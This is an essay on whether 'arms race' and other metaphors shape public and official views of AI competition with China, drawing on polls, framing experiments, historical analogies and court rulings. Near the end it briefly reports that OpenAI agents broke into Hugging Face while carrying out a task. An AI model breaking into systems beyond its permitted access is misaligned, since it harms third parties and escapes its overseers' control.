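Gallup's survey shows most clearly that many people want both safety rules and an American lead in AI. Eighty percent preferred to keep safety rules, and 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 percent must have given both answers, because the two shares exceed 100 percent by 59 points. Most respondents were also aware of the competition, since 85 percent agreed that it was already under way.

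These answers are consistent because only the question about a trade-off requires people to consider what they would give up. Someone can think it matters a great deal to arrive on time and still refuse to drive at 100 miles an hour.

People may also doubt that the trade-off is real. The phrase "even if it means falling behind" implies that rules would, or at least might, make America lose its lead. Someone who believes that safe products win in the end can support the rules without expecting America to fall behind. Their answer is then evidence of what they think of rules, but much weaker evidence of how they value leadership.

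Other people accept the trade-off and still choose caution. In the America's New Majority Project's poll, 43 percent agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, but only 33 percent wanted rapid development even after considering that threat. So at least a tenth of the sample thought Chinese leadership was the greater risk but did not favor rapid development.

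A University of Maryland survey also suggests that people can find an argument convincing and still decide against it. In summer 2025, the university's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults arguments about proposals to regulate AI. Majorities of 59 to 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. The researchers still concluded that the public was warier of unconstrained AI than of government regulation.

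Finally, fear of losing an AI race to China can lead people to support a treaty as well as faster development. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Focus groups are too small to establish how common this view is, and such an agreement would meet much suspicion, since 74 percent of people in the America's New Majority Project's poll did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with one.

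### Do Americans think they are behind?

Pew also asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, a more factual question than the one about leadership. Thirty-six percent of Americans said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure.

If we judge by the most capable models, the 36 percent who named China were wrong, because Chinese models were still behind in the summer of 2026. But the question is loose enough that someone thinking of factory robots or electricity supply might have had good reasons to name China. A better question would ask which country had produced the most capable model.

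People may have been overestimating China's AI capability relative to America's as early as 2018. That year, Zhang and Dafoe asked half of their participants to rate American research and development in AI and the other half to rate China's. About 46 percent rated America's above average or best in the world, compared with 53 percent for China's. Zhang and Dafoe thought this might reflect news stories about China catching up, and cited an estimate that China's capability was about half of America's.

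Talk of a race could plausibly lead people to believe that China is ahead, because those who urge a country to speed up AI development tend to stress how close its rival is. But no poll here shows that it does. Pew found that people who use chatbots were more likely than others to say the United States is ahead (16 percent versus 9 percent), but equally likely to say China is. Using AI seems to have made people more willing to give an answer, but no less likely to think China is ahead.

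### Experiments outside the United States

In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of the competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share their personal data. If Chinese companies can use such data to improve their AI, sharing it looks like a small sacrifice for the country.

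*Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, a registered plan for an experiment of this kind, uses one text that stresses competition between the two countries and another that stresses hostile American policies. The distinction is useful because people may respond differently to competition than to hostility. But both texts also give people information, so they don't isolate the effect of a word.

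In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) argues that the same nationalist feelings can make people reject foreign AI and support domestic AI. If so, a survey about "AI" in general could miss the effect of arms-race language. People who hear about a rival might become more worried about the rival's systems and more relaxed about their own country's, and the two changes would cancel out.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the widest recent experiment, which found that people in very different countries want much the same thing. It was run in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The experiment was a *conjoint* one, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a policy and work out from people's choices how much each feature matters. People generally preferred safety to innovation and tended to prefer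 international collaboration to national authority. The preference for safety held in both China and the United States, the supposed racers, and it held for AI in warfare as well as in workplaces and policing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that years of talk about a race have persuaded the public to put speed first, though we can't know how strong the preference for safety would have been without that talk.

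Being in a race may affect people more than hearing about one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money right away, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as to people's taste for risk. Every version had the same competitive structure, so the experiment can't show the effect of the word "race". It does suggest that believing China is ahead could matter more than the metaphor, at least for people who make the decisions.

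### What a clean test would compare

No experiment described here changes only the words "arms race". A simple one would give people the same short report but vary whether it says the United States and China are "in an arms race", "in a race" or "competing" to develop advanced AI. "Race" and "arms race" need separate groups because "race" suggests a winner and "arms race" suggests weapons. The policy questions that follow should use none of these phrases.

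Half of each group should also read a few accurate facts about China's progress. Researchers could then separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the information, and see whether the wording matters less to people who know the facts. To test the effect of naming China, they could replace "China" with "other countries" in some versions.

The outcomes should include Zhang and Dafoe's two policies and a choice about safety rules that states the drawbacks of each option. They should also include beliefs, such as which country people think has the most capable model and how likely they think China would be to act carefully if the United States did. Only the first can be checked against a known answer, but the second determines whether racing makes sense in the assurance game.

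Such a test would need many participants. With about 500 people in each group, Zhang and Dafoe had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations, larger than the only effect they found. The average word-level metaphor changes attitudes far less than that, though an effect on beliefs might be easier to detect.

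## Are policymakers swayed by metaphors too?

Even if arms-race language hardly sways the public, it could matter a great deal if it sways the few thousand people who write and apply the rules. Officials might be harder to sway than voters because they have advisers, briefings and settled views. Hartman found that apt metaphors worked particularly well on politically unsophisticated citizens, and few officials fit that description. But a senator who knows the federal budget well may know little about machine learning, and may have only a metaphor to rely on.

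### Do officials respond like everyone else?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that Kertzer compared 162 effects from 26 studies. The two groups responded differently in 39 cases (24 percent), and in only 19 (12 percent) after a correction for the number of tests.

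Despite that finding, results from the public may not carry over to officials. Guntermann and Lenz confirmed the calculation, but they also found that most of the experiments had no detectable effect on the public and most had none on the elites. The two groups may therefore look alike because neither responded to the messages. Among the 28 effects that were significant for the public, elites responded differently in 12.

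Small samples are another problem. Suppose a study splits 50 officials into two equal groups and does the same with 1,000 members of the public. It would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that officials respond differently only if the metaphor's effects on officials and the public were about 0.8 standard deviations apart. The average political metaphor has an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, so researchers couldn't use such a study to tell whether officials ignore metaphors or respond to them several times as strongly as the public does.

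Kertzer also compared the foreign-policy opinions of elites and the public. The correlation between them ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across the surveys, and from 0.76 to 0.90 once he adjusted for demographics. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that many gaps in attitudes come from "basic compositional differences" rather than expertise. If so, being an official may protect someone from a misleading metaphor less than one would hope.

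The clearest evidence that wording can move politicians comes from a problem about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. As Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* (2014) explains, one version offers a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. The other describes the same options as 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that everyone dies. For *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave the problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to 1,557 citizens of those countries. The results below are from the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, and the last column converts them to Cohen's d with the formula used earlier for the crime experiments.

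| | Chose the gamble when the text counted lives saved | Chose the gamble when the text counted deaths | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 41% | 80% | 0.95 |
| Citizens | 36% | 71% | 0.80 |

The politicians were at least as easily swayed as the citizens, though chance could easily explain the small difference. The sample wasn't perfectly representative; New Democrats, for example, made up half the Canadian politicians who took part but only a third of the House of Commons. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2019) found the same kind of effect in a later experiment with 440 American local politicians. It also found that reminding politicians of their accountability to voters made them take more risks, but only if they planned to run again. Officials have incentives that ordinary survey participants lack,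 and these can change how they respond.

Neither experiment used a metaphor. Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss produces one of the strongest framing effects known, and the effect on the citizens here was about seven times that of the average political metaphor. Wording can clearly influence politicians, but these experiments don't show that the words "arms race" would change their minds.

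### An experiment on 7,300 legislators

One large experiment did involve both officials and AI. In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, randomly sending each one of six messages (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some emails told a story, either about growing competition between the United States and China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control message described only the think tank.

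The researchers recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet, and who registered for or attended a webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with the control message, and expert information was about as effective. The geopolitical and economic messages, which included talk of rivalry with China, did no better than those about ethics and social effects.

The 30 percent is relative to the control group, so it may still mean very few extra clicks. According to the published paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the emails went to legislative offices, so staff may have done some of the clicking. More importantly, the experiment didn't measure opinions or votes, and a legislator can open a story about China without agreeing with it. The experiment does show that a story can get a legislator's attention about as well as facts can, which matters when hundreds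 of issues compete for that attention.

Attention to ethics may also matter less than the clicks suggest. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on American AI policy, found that social and ethical questions receive a lot of attention, but that policymakers partly fold them into concerns about innovation and geopolitical competition.

### Munich, Korea and Dien Bien Phu

Historians can study real decisions that experiments can't reproduce. On 21 July 1965, President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to discuss sending 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) describes how George Ball, a senior State Department official, opposed the plan and three colleagues each argued against him. Then Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, said that staying out carried a greater risk of a third world war than going in. "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence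 at Munich?" he asked. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

Khong sets out the logic of such a remark. Western indolence at Munich led to a world war, and the West was being indolent about Vietnam, so indolence about Vietnam would lead to a world war. The conclusion is carried over from Munich, and nothing in Vietnam itself had yet shown it to be true.

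Khong argues that leaders use analogies to think as well as to persuade. An analogy helps them define the situation, judge the stakes, find possible remedies, and assess whether each remedy is likely to succeed, morally right and dangerous. The three analogies that mattered most in 1965 had different implications. Munich suggested that the stakes were enormous. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, suggested that the Americans would lose too. Korea suggested that the United States could defend a southern ally against a communist north, but also that going too far might bring China into the war, as it had in 1950.

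Johnson's advisers may have already made up their minds and then picked historical analogies to justify their choice. To test this, Khong compared the analogies that officials used in public with those they used in private, since an analogy meant only to sell a policy should appear mainly in speeches. He also interviewed surviving officials, including Ball. Finally, he used a *congruence procedure*, in which he worked out which option each analogy favoured and checked this against the option Johnson chose and the ones he rejected.

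Johnson sent the troops but refused to bomb North Vietnam with everything he had. The Munich analogy can explain why he intervened but not why he held back, while the Korea analogy can explain both. This is the best part of Khong's case, because someone who only wanted an excuse for sending troops would not have needed an analogy that also gave a reason for restraint.

The evidence still falls short of proof. Johnson had other reasons to keep the war small, including his expensive programme of domestic social reform. Speakers may use analogies to persuade even in private meetings, and Lodge was arguing for a position that most of the room already held. Khong's method can show that an analogy fits a decision better than its rivals do, but it can't show what Johnson would have decided in July 1965 without the Korea analogy.

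Analogies don't always mislead officials, either. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy worried about repeating the mistakes of 1914 and about launching a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. These comparisons helped persuade him to choose a naval blockade over an air strike. The historian Ernest May found that American policymakers' analogies had almost always misguided them, but this may overstate the problem, because historians have more reason to study disasters than decisions that went smoothly.

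### From the laboratory to the courtroom

AI policy has no comparable archive of declassified meetings. LawAI's review instead describes five stages at which a metaphor could affect what happens to a new technology, and most of its examples come from older technologies.

| Stage | What a metaphor might influence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | What engineers and investors work on | Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" may have kept engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1 |
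| Research | Which disciplines study the effects | Comparing software code to legal text drew in legal scholars |
| Agenda | Which problems get attention | Stress on gruesome injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers, but did less for those against "killer robots" |
| Policymaking | Which remedies come to mind | Early debates about nanotechnology borrowed from asbestos and genetically modified organisms |
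| Law | Which existing rules apply | American courts compared search engines to newspaper editorials |

The stages are a useful list of places to look for a metaphor's influence. They also show why an experiment on individual opinions might miss something, since a metaphor could affect which experts are invited to a hearing without changing the mind of anyone there. But most of the examples show only that a metaphor and a policy appeared together. For example, LawAI reports that the American military's idea of "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict, like land or sea, expanded its role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The military may, however, have adopted the idea because it already wanted that role.

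For policymaking, the review also cites the 2011 crime experiments, which did not involve officials.

LawAI's catalogue of 55 analogies has a similar limit. It lists what each comparison "emphasizes to policy actors", linking "weapon" to the laws of war and "tool" to reliability and engineering. These are an expert's sensible predictions of how officials will read a metaphor, and most are untested. A study LawAI cites offers more direct evidence. It found that policymakers favour definitions of AI based on human-like performance, while researchers favour definitions based on what the technology does. The study suggests that this might turn policymakers' attention towards future threats, but it could equally be that people who already worry about future threats prefer such definitions.

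### Collage tool or art inspector?

The influence of metaphors is easier to see in courts, because judges have to give reasons. In 2023 three artists sued the companies behind several image generators, including Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. The artists called the generators "sophisticated collage tools" that stored compressed copies of the training pictures and combined them. Some critics of the lawsuit said a better comparison was an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting.

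The choice matters because copyright protects a picture but not facts about it. If the model contains copies, making or distributing it may itself infringe copyright. If it contains only measurements, the artists have a much weaker case, although they could still object to the copying needed for training.

Stable Diffusion is not quite like a collage tool or an inspector taking measurements. Stability's chief executive had said that it compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into two gigabytes. At that ratio, 50,000 to one, it could not keep a usable copy of every picture, and a collage tool would have kept far more. Yet in 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, concentrating on pictures that appeared many times in the training data, got it to reproduce about a hundred of them almost exactly. An inspector with only a notebook of measurements could not have done that.

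The judge in the artists' case, William Orrick, examined the artists' metaphor rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. In October 2023 he dismissed most of the claims but let the artists revise them, and told them to explain what they meant by "compressed copies". In August 2024 he allowed the revised copyright claims to proceed, citing the chief executive's remark. He reasoned that a model might contain a work even if it stored the work as mathematics. He decided only that the artists' account was plausible enough to investigate.

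The High Court in London came closer to the inspector's side in November 2025, in a case between the picture agency Getty Images and Stability. It held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because the model did not store the pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which had taken place outside Britain. A week later, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics, which they could produce nearly word for word. The courts applied different laws to different evidence, and what a model could reproduce seems to have mattered more than what anyone called it.

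In June 2025, two judges in California ruled within days of each other on the use of books to train language models. They disagreed about an analogy but reached the same result on training. Judge William Alsup compared training a language model to teaching schoolchildren to write, and found that the training was *fair use*, a use of copyrighted work that American law permits without the owner's consent. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works. He ruled for the AI company, Meta, anyway, because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. The disagreement could still decide later cases, since Chhabria added that such training would be unlawful in many circumstances.

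### How the race with China reached Washington

Unlike "collage tool", the story of an AI race with China has influential believers in both American parties. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) One official later concluded the claim was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

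The story soon appeared in official documents. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt warned about China's progress and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, and some of the people who shaped them had worked for the commission or for think tanks with similar views. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

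President Trump kept the race metaphor but changed the policy. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 proved Trump right to do so, because Biden's rules had held back American companies. Trump's *AI Action Plan* of 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI.

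Officials have therefore used the same race metaphor to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to stop China from reaching AGI first. Sacks argued for selling more chips, so that the world would run on American technology. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* calls it contradictory to sell China advanced chips while resisting regulation in order to beat China, and attributes the contradiction to a wish to enrich technology billionaires. But selling chips and resisting regulation are consistent if winning means gaining market share. The goal of the race changed between the administrations. Biden's team feared that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance, while several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. These beliefs about AGI appear to have influenced policy more than the word "race", which both sides used.

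Companies have also used the race story against rules that have little to do with defence. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of large technology companies, says industry interests "cynically" promote the race as an argument against antitrust enforcement. It points out that an executive order from the Biden administration instead treated a competitive technology industry as the best way to serve the national interest.

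Transformer shows clearly who told the story and what they stood to gain. It shows less clearly what officials would have done without it. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI also became far more useful in those years. The magazine discloses that its main funder also supported two of the research institutes it names as influences on Biden's policy.

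### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials describe AI differently. China's main economic planning body has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. According to Transformer, the government's "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests something more like electricity than a bomb. ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race* contrasts Sacks, who likens the competition to the space race of the 1960s, with Premier Li Qiang, who at the United Nations offered other countries cooperation based on "mutual respect and mutual benefit".

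We shouldn't take this at face value, any more than we should American speeches. China has fewer advanced chips than the US, so it has good reason to prefer cooperation to a contest over computing power, and its 2017 plan was openly ambitious. China's actions are better evidence. Transformer notes that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led push towards AGI would probably require. That is evidence against the claim that Beijing is racing to build AGI first, but not against the broader claim that it wants to lead in AI.

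American language may also affect the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the *AI Action Plan* came out. A Chinese participant said its opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests officials may respond more to a rival's metaphors than to their own.

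### Influence or justification?

Mumford (2015) argues in *Parallels, prescience and the past* that since the September 11 attacks, leaders have increasingly chosen analogies to justify what their ideology already favoured. Supporters of the Iraq war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents compared the war to Vietnam. Barnes and Hicks found that British voters seem to have used the household-budget analogy in the same way.

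But one of Mumford's own examples suggests otherwise. The day after the attacks, President Bush complained in a private meeting that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War, which he considered the wrong analogy. He was thinking of Vietnam and wanted to prepare Americans for a long war instead of a quick, spectacular strike. Vietnam was an unflattering comparison for a president who only wanted to sell a war.

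Some evidence could show whether metaphors influence AI policy or only justify it. Private records would show whether officials spoke of a race before they settled on a policy or only afterwards. Khong's test of unwelcome implications would also help. If officials use the race story only as an excuse, they should drop it whenever it implies a policy their allies dislike. The export controls of 2022 are a partial example of officials keeping the story anyway, because the controls cost American chip-makers sales, and Nvidia, the largest of them, has called such controls misguided. But Anthropic's leaders supported strict controls, so the policy did not go against the interests of the whole industry.

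A metaphor could also affect policy without persuading any officials. Samm Sacks told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If this is true, the word works by making a bill easier to defend to colleagues and voters. Legislators would then pass measures they already liked but could not otherwise get through, and a survey of their beliefs would find no change.

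Researchers could test for both kinds of influence by sending state legislators a briefing on an AI bill, either with or without the words "arms race". If all 7,300 legislators replied, the test could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.07 standard deviations. If only a tenth replied, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about 0.2, which is larger than the average effect of a political metaphor. The questions should cover what legislators believe about China's progress, whether they support the bill, and whether they think they could defend a vote for it in public.

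## Which framings leave people better informed about AI?

Most experiments on AI wording have measured whether people's views changed, but not whether the new views were accurate. One of the few attempts to correct people's beliefs comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to explain social issues. In a study released in May 2026, the institute looked for messages about AI that would clear up misconceptions, make people more aware of bias in AI systems and build support for regulation.

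### Thirty-two messages

FrameWorks ran three online experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. It randomly assigned each person either to read a short message, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, or to go straight to the questions. Everyone then rated statements about AI and bias, what AI can do, and policies such as independent audits.

In the first experiment, one message simply defined AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. Another added that AI can amplify society's biases. A third said that AI breaks data into shreds and tapes them back together by the rules of an algorithm, which can distort the result. FrameWorks wrote each message both with and without a statement that AI lacks human awareness or consciousness. The later experiments tested another 26 messages, including one in which AI "echoes" society's biases. (Interviewers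 had also tried out steroids, a telescope and a woodworking saw.)

The table shows the effects that the FrameWorks Institute published in support of its recommendations, as percentage changes from the group that read nothing. A "marginal" result has a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, and FrameWorks says it doesn't usually base recommendations on such results.

| Message | Belief | Change | Strength of evidence |
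|---|---|---|---|
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −4.0% | Significant |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% | Marginal |
| AI echoes bias | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% | Neither |
| AI echoes bias and the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% | Significant |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% | One significant, one marginal |
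| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | AI is unbiased, biased AI causes harm, biased generative AI causes harm | −3.0% and −3.2% for the first belief, +2.8% to +7.2% for the others | Of six results, two significant and two marginal |

FrameWorks asked in detail about policy support but published no figures on it, or on the effects of the "shred" messages or the plain definitions. It published only the figures behind its recommendations, so the gaps don't prove that those effects were zero. Its toolkit for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), nevertheless says that framing AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation. The published evidence for this comes from interviews, in which people who had read about power thought of remedies such as stricter rules for the industry.

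The experiments included 7,867 people in total, but dividing them among so many messages also reduced the experiments' statistical power. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 225 people. A difference between groups then had to reach about 0.18 standard deviations to be significant, and the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 0.26 or more. Some of the significant effects are probably exaggerated, because a weak effect reaches significance in groups this small only when chance inflates it. Even if no message worked, testing 32 messages on five sets of questions would produce about eight significant results by chance.

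### Did the metaphors do the work?

Participants who read that AI amplifies bias also read a definition of AI and an explanation of how biased data lead to biased results. The control group read none of this, so the experiment can't separate the metaphor's effect from the explanation's. Another message, that AI is only as good as its data, described much the same process without an echo or an amplifier. It produced the largest effect in the table, which suggests the explanation mattered more than the metaphor.

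FrameWorks could check this more directly. In the third experiment, the basic "echo" and "amplify" messages were almost identical apart from the metaphor, but the published results cover different beliefs for each. The metaphors also imply different things, since an echo is usually fainter than the original sound and an amplifier makes it louder. Whether an AI system weakens, repeats or strengthens a bias depends on the system.

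The questions were also rather close to the messages. Someone who reads that AI needs people to work, and then rejects the statement that AI doesn't need humans, may only be repeating the message. The circuit problems were a harder test, because students had to use a comparison to work out something they hadn't been told.

Even a message meant to inform can give readers the wrong explanation of how AI causes harm. In one example that the FrameWorks Institute recommends, health insurers' AI treats low past spending as a sign of high risk. It therefore labels many Black patients high-risk, because they have historically spent less, and excludes them from extra care. But a system that looks for patients who need extra care would choose the high-risk ones. The danger is that the system treats low spending as a sign of good health, and so passes over sick patients who couldn't afford much treatment.

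### Who decides what counts as a misconception?

FrameWorks scored its participants against its own list of false statements about AI. Some of them are plainly false, but others are harder to mark:

| Statement that FrameWorks counts as false | On the evidence of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can do everything that humans can do | False |
| The outcomes generated by AI are always accurate | False |
| AI can think and reason just like humans can | False if it means "in the same way", much closer to true if it means "as well" |
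| AI does not need human input | False of building AI, but agents can carry out long tasks without further instructions |
| AI can develop a consciousness | Unknown |
| AI algorithms have safeguards against bad data | True of some systems and false of others |

The statement about reasoning is now the most outdated. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. FrameWorks would give the same mark to someone who rightly rejects the statement because a language model works differently from a brain and someone who wrongly rejects it because they think AI can't work through a hard problem.

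Questions about AI consciousness are different because nobody knows the answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that the median AI researcher saw a 25 percent chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and a 50 percent chance by 2050. The public's median estimates were 30 percent by 2034 and 50 percent by 2050. These forecasts may be badly wrong, but expecting such a system within decades isn't a misconception in the way that "AI is always accurate" is, since the typical AI researcher thinks it is as likely as not.

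### Is less fear of a takeover an improvement?

The FrameWorks Institute also counts it as a success when people stop worrying that AI will take over. In its focus groups and interviews, people who had expected AI to dominate humanity seemed reassured to read that it is not conscious. The conversation then moved away from what the institute calls "unrealized dystopian concerns".

FrameWorks has sensible reasons for wanting this. People who picture AI as an outside force tend to overlook those who choose its data, design it and act on its results. They may conclude that nobody can do anything about it, or that a machine's answer must be objective. Meanwhile, a police force may already be sending patrols to the wrong neighbourhood because of biased arrest records. "Finding patterns in data" is a good description of systems that score people in this way, and fear of a robot uprising does little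 to help people understand them. FrameWorks admits that its definition leaves out technical detail, because it aimed to explain AI's social effects.

A researcher who worries about advanced AI would object that the reassurance, which FrameWorks would count as progress, depends on a bad inference. The statement "AI isn't conscious" may well be true, but someone who concludes from it that AI can't get out of control is wrong. Whether a system is conscious has little bearing on whether it is dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only the ability to find a way in and a task that led them there, not feelings.

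The toolkit has a similar weakness. It suggests telling people that AI "reflects the choices humans make", but this message can hide the possibility of an accident. OpenAI's staff were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, but none of them chose to have their agents attack another company. The toolkit also advises against saying that AI "thinks" or "decides", although Hou and colleagues found that such words made almost no difference to readers' views.

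FrameWorks's case would be stronger if fear of catastrophe made people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it does in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in the two experiments that measured this.

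Reading about catastrophe didn't consistently reduce people's concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after a correction for multiple tests. The next, larger experiment found a small, non-significant rise. Individuals can evidently worry about both. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that this leaves open whether talk of catastrophe diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

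Nobody yet knows whether AI will take over, so a fair survey would leave such questions out of its accuracy score and report the answers separately.

### Which way should a message move people?

Forecasts with a deadline are easier to score. Todd compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened and found that almost everyone expected too little. The public did worst, along with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

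Todd was more bullish than most, but he still greatly underestimated AI's progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, some 28 years earlier than that forecast.

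A message that raised people's expectations about the speed of AI progress would probably have brought them closer to the truth. Defining AI as a pattern-finding process seems more likely to lower those expectations, though FrameWorks didn't ask people for forecasts.

But more dramatic messages are not always more accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The *Brier score*, which measures the accuracy of forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability a person gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in 2025 someone gave two events a 10 percent chance each of happening by October 2026, and that a dramatic message raised both estimates to 30 percent.

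| Event by October 2026 | Did it happen? | Score at 10% | Score at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores above 90 percent on FrontierMath | Yes | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| AI causes large job losses | No | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The person's average score improves from 0.41 to 0.29, but the forecast about jobs gets worse. A good message would have raised the first estimate and left the second unchanged, so a single measure of how impressed or worried people are can't show whether they are better informed.

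Forecasters can also overestimate how fast AI will improve. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. Todd still considers the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

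Todd's evidence is a limited guide to framing. Many of the forecasts depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so missing them was closer to making one large error than a dozen separate ones. If progress slows, the message that would have corrected people's expectations in 2025 could mislead them in 2027.

Expert opinion can't safely replace observed outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared risk estimates from the audience at a Harvard book talk with those from an earlier survey of AI researchers. This comparison is reasonable when nothing better exists, but the 2054 forecast suggests that a large group of researchers can be far from the truth.

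### Messages that appeal and messages that inform

Campaigners often test messages for a different purpose, which is to find out what will make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

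Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Extinction scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. The method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message could still persuade people, and the highest-ranked might not get anyone to sign anything. Extinction's low score also doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. Each theme was represented by only three messages, and mental health scored low mainly because of one line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

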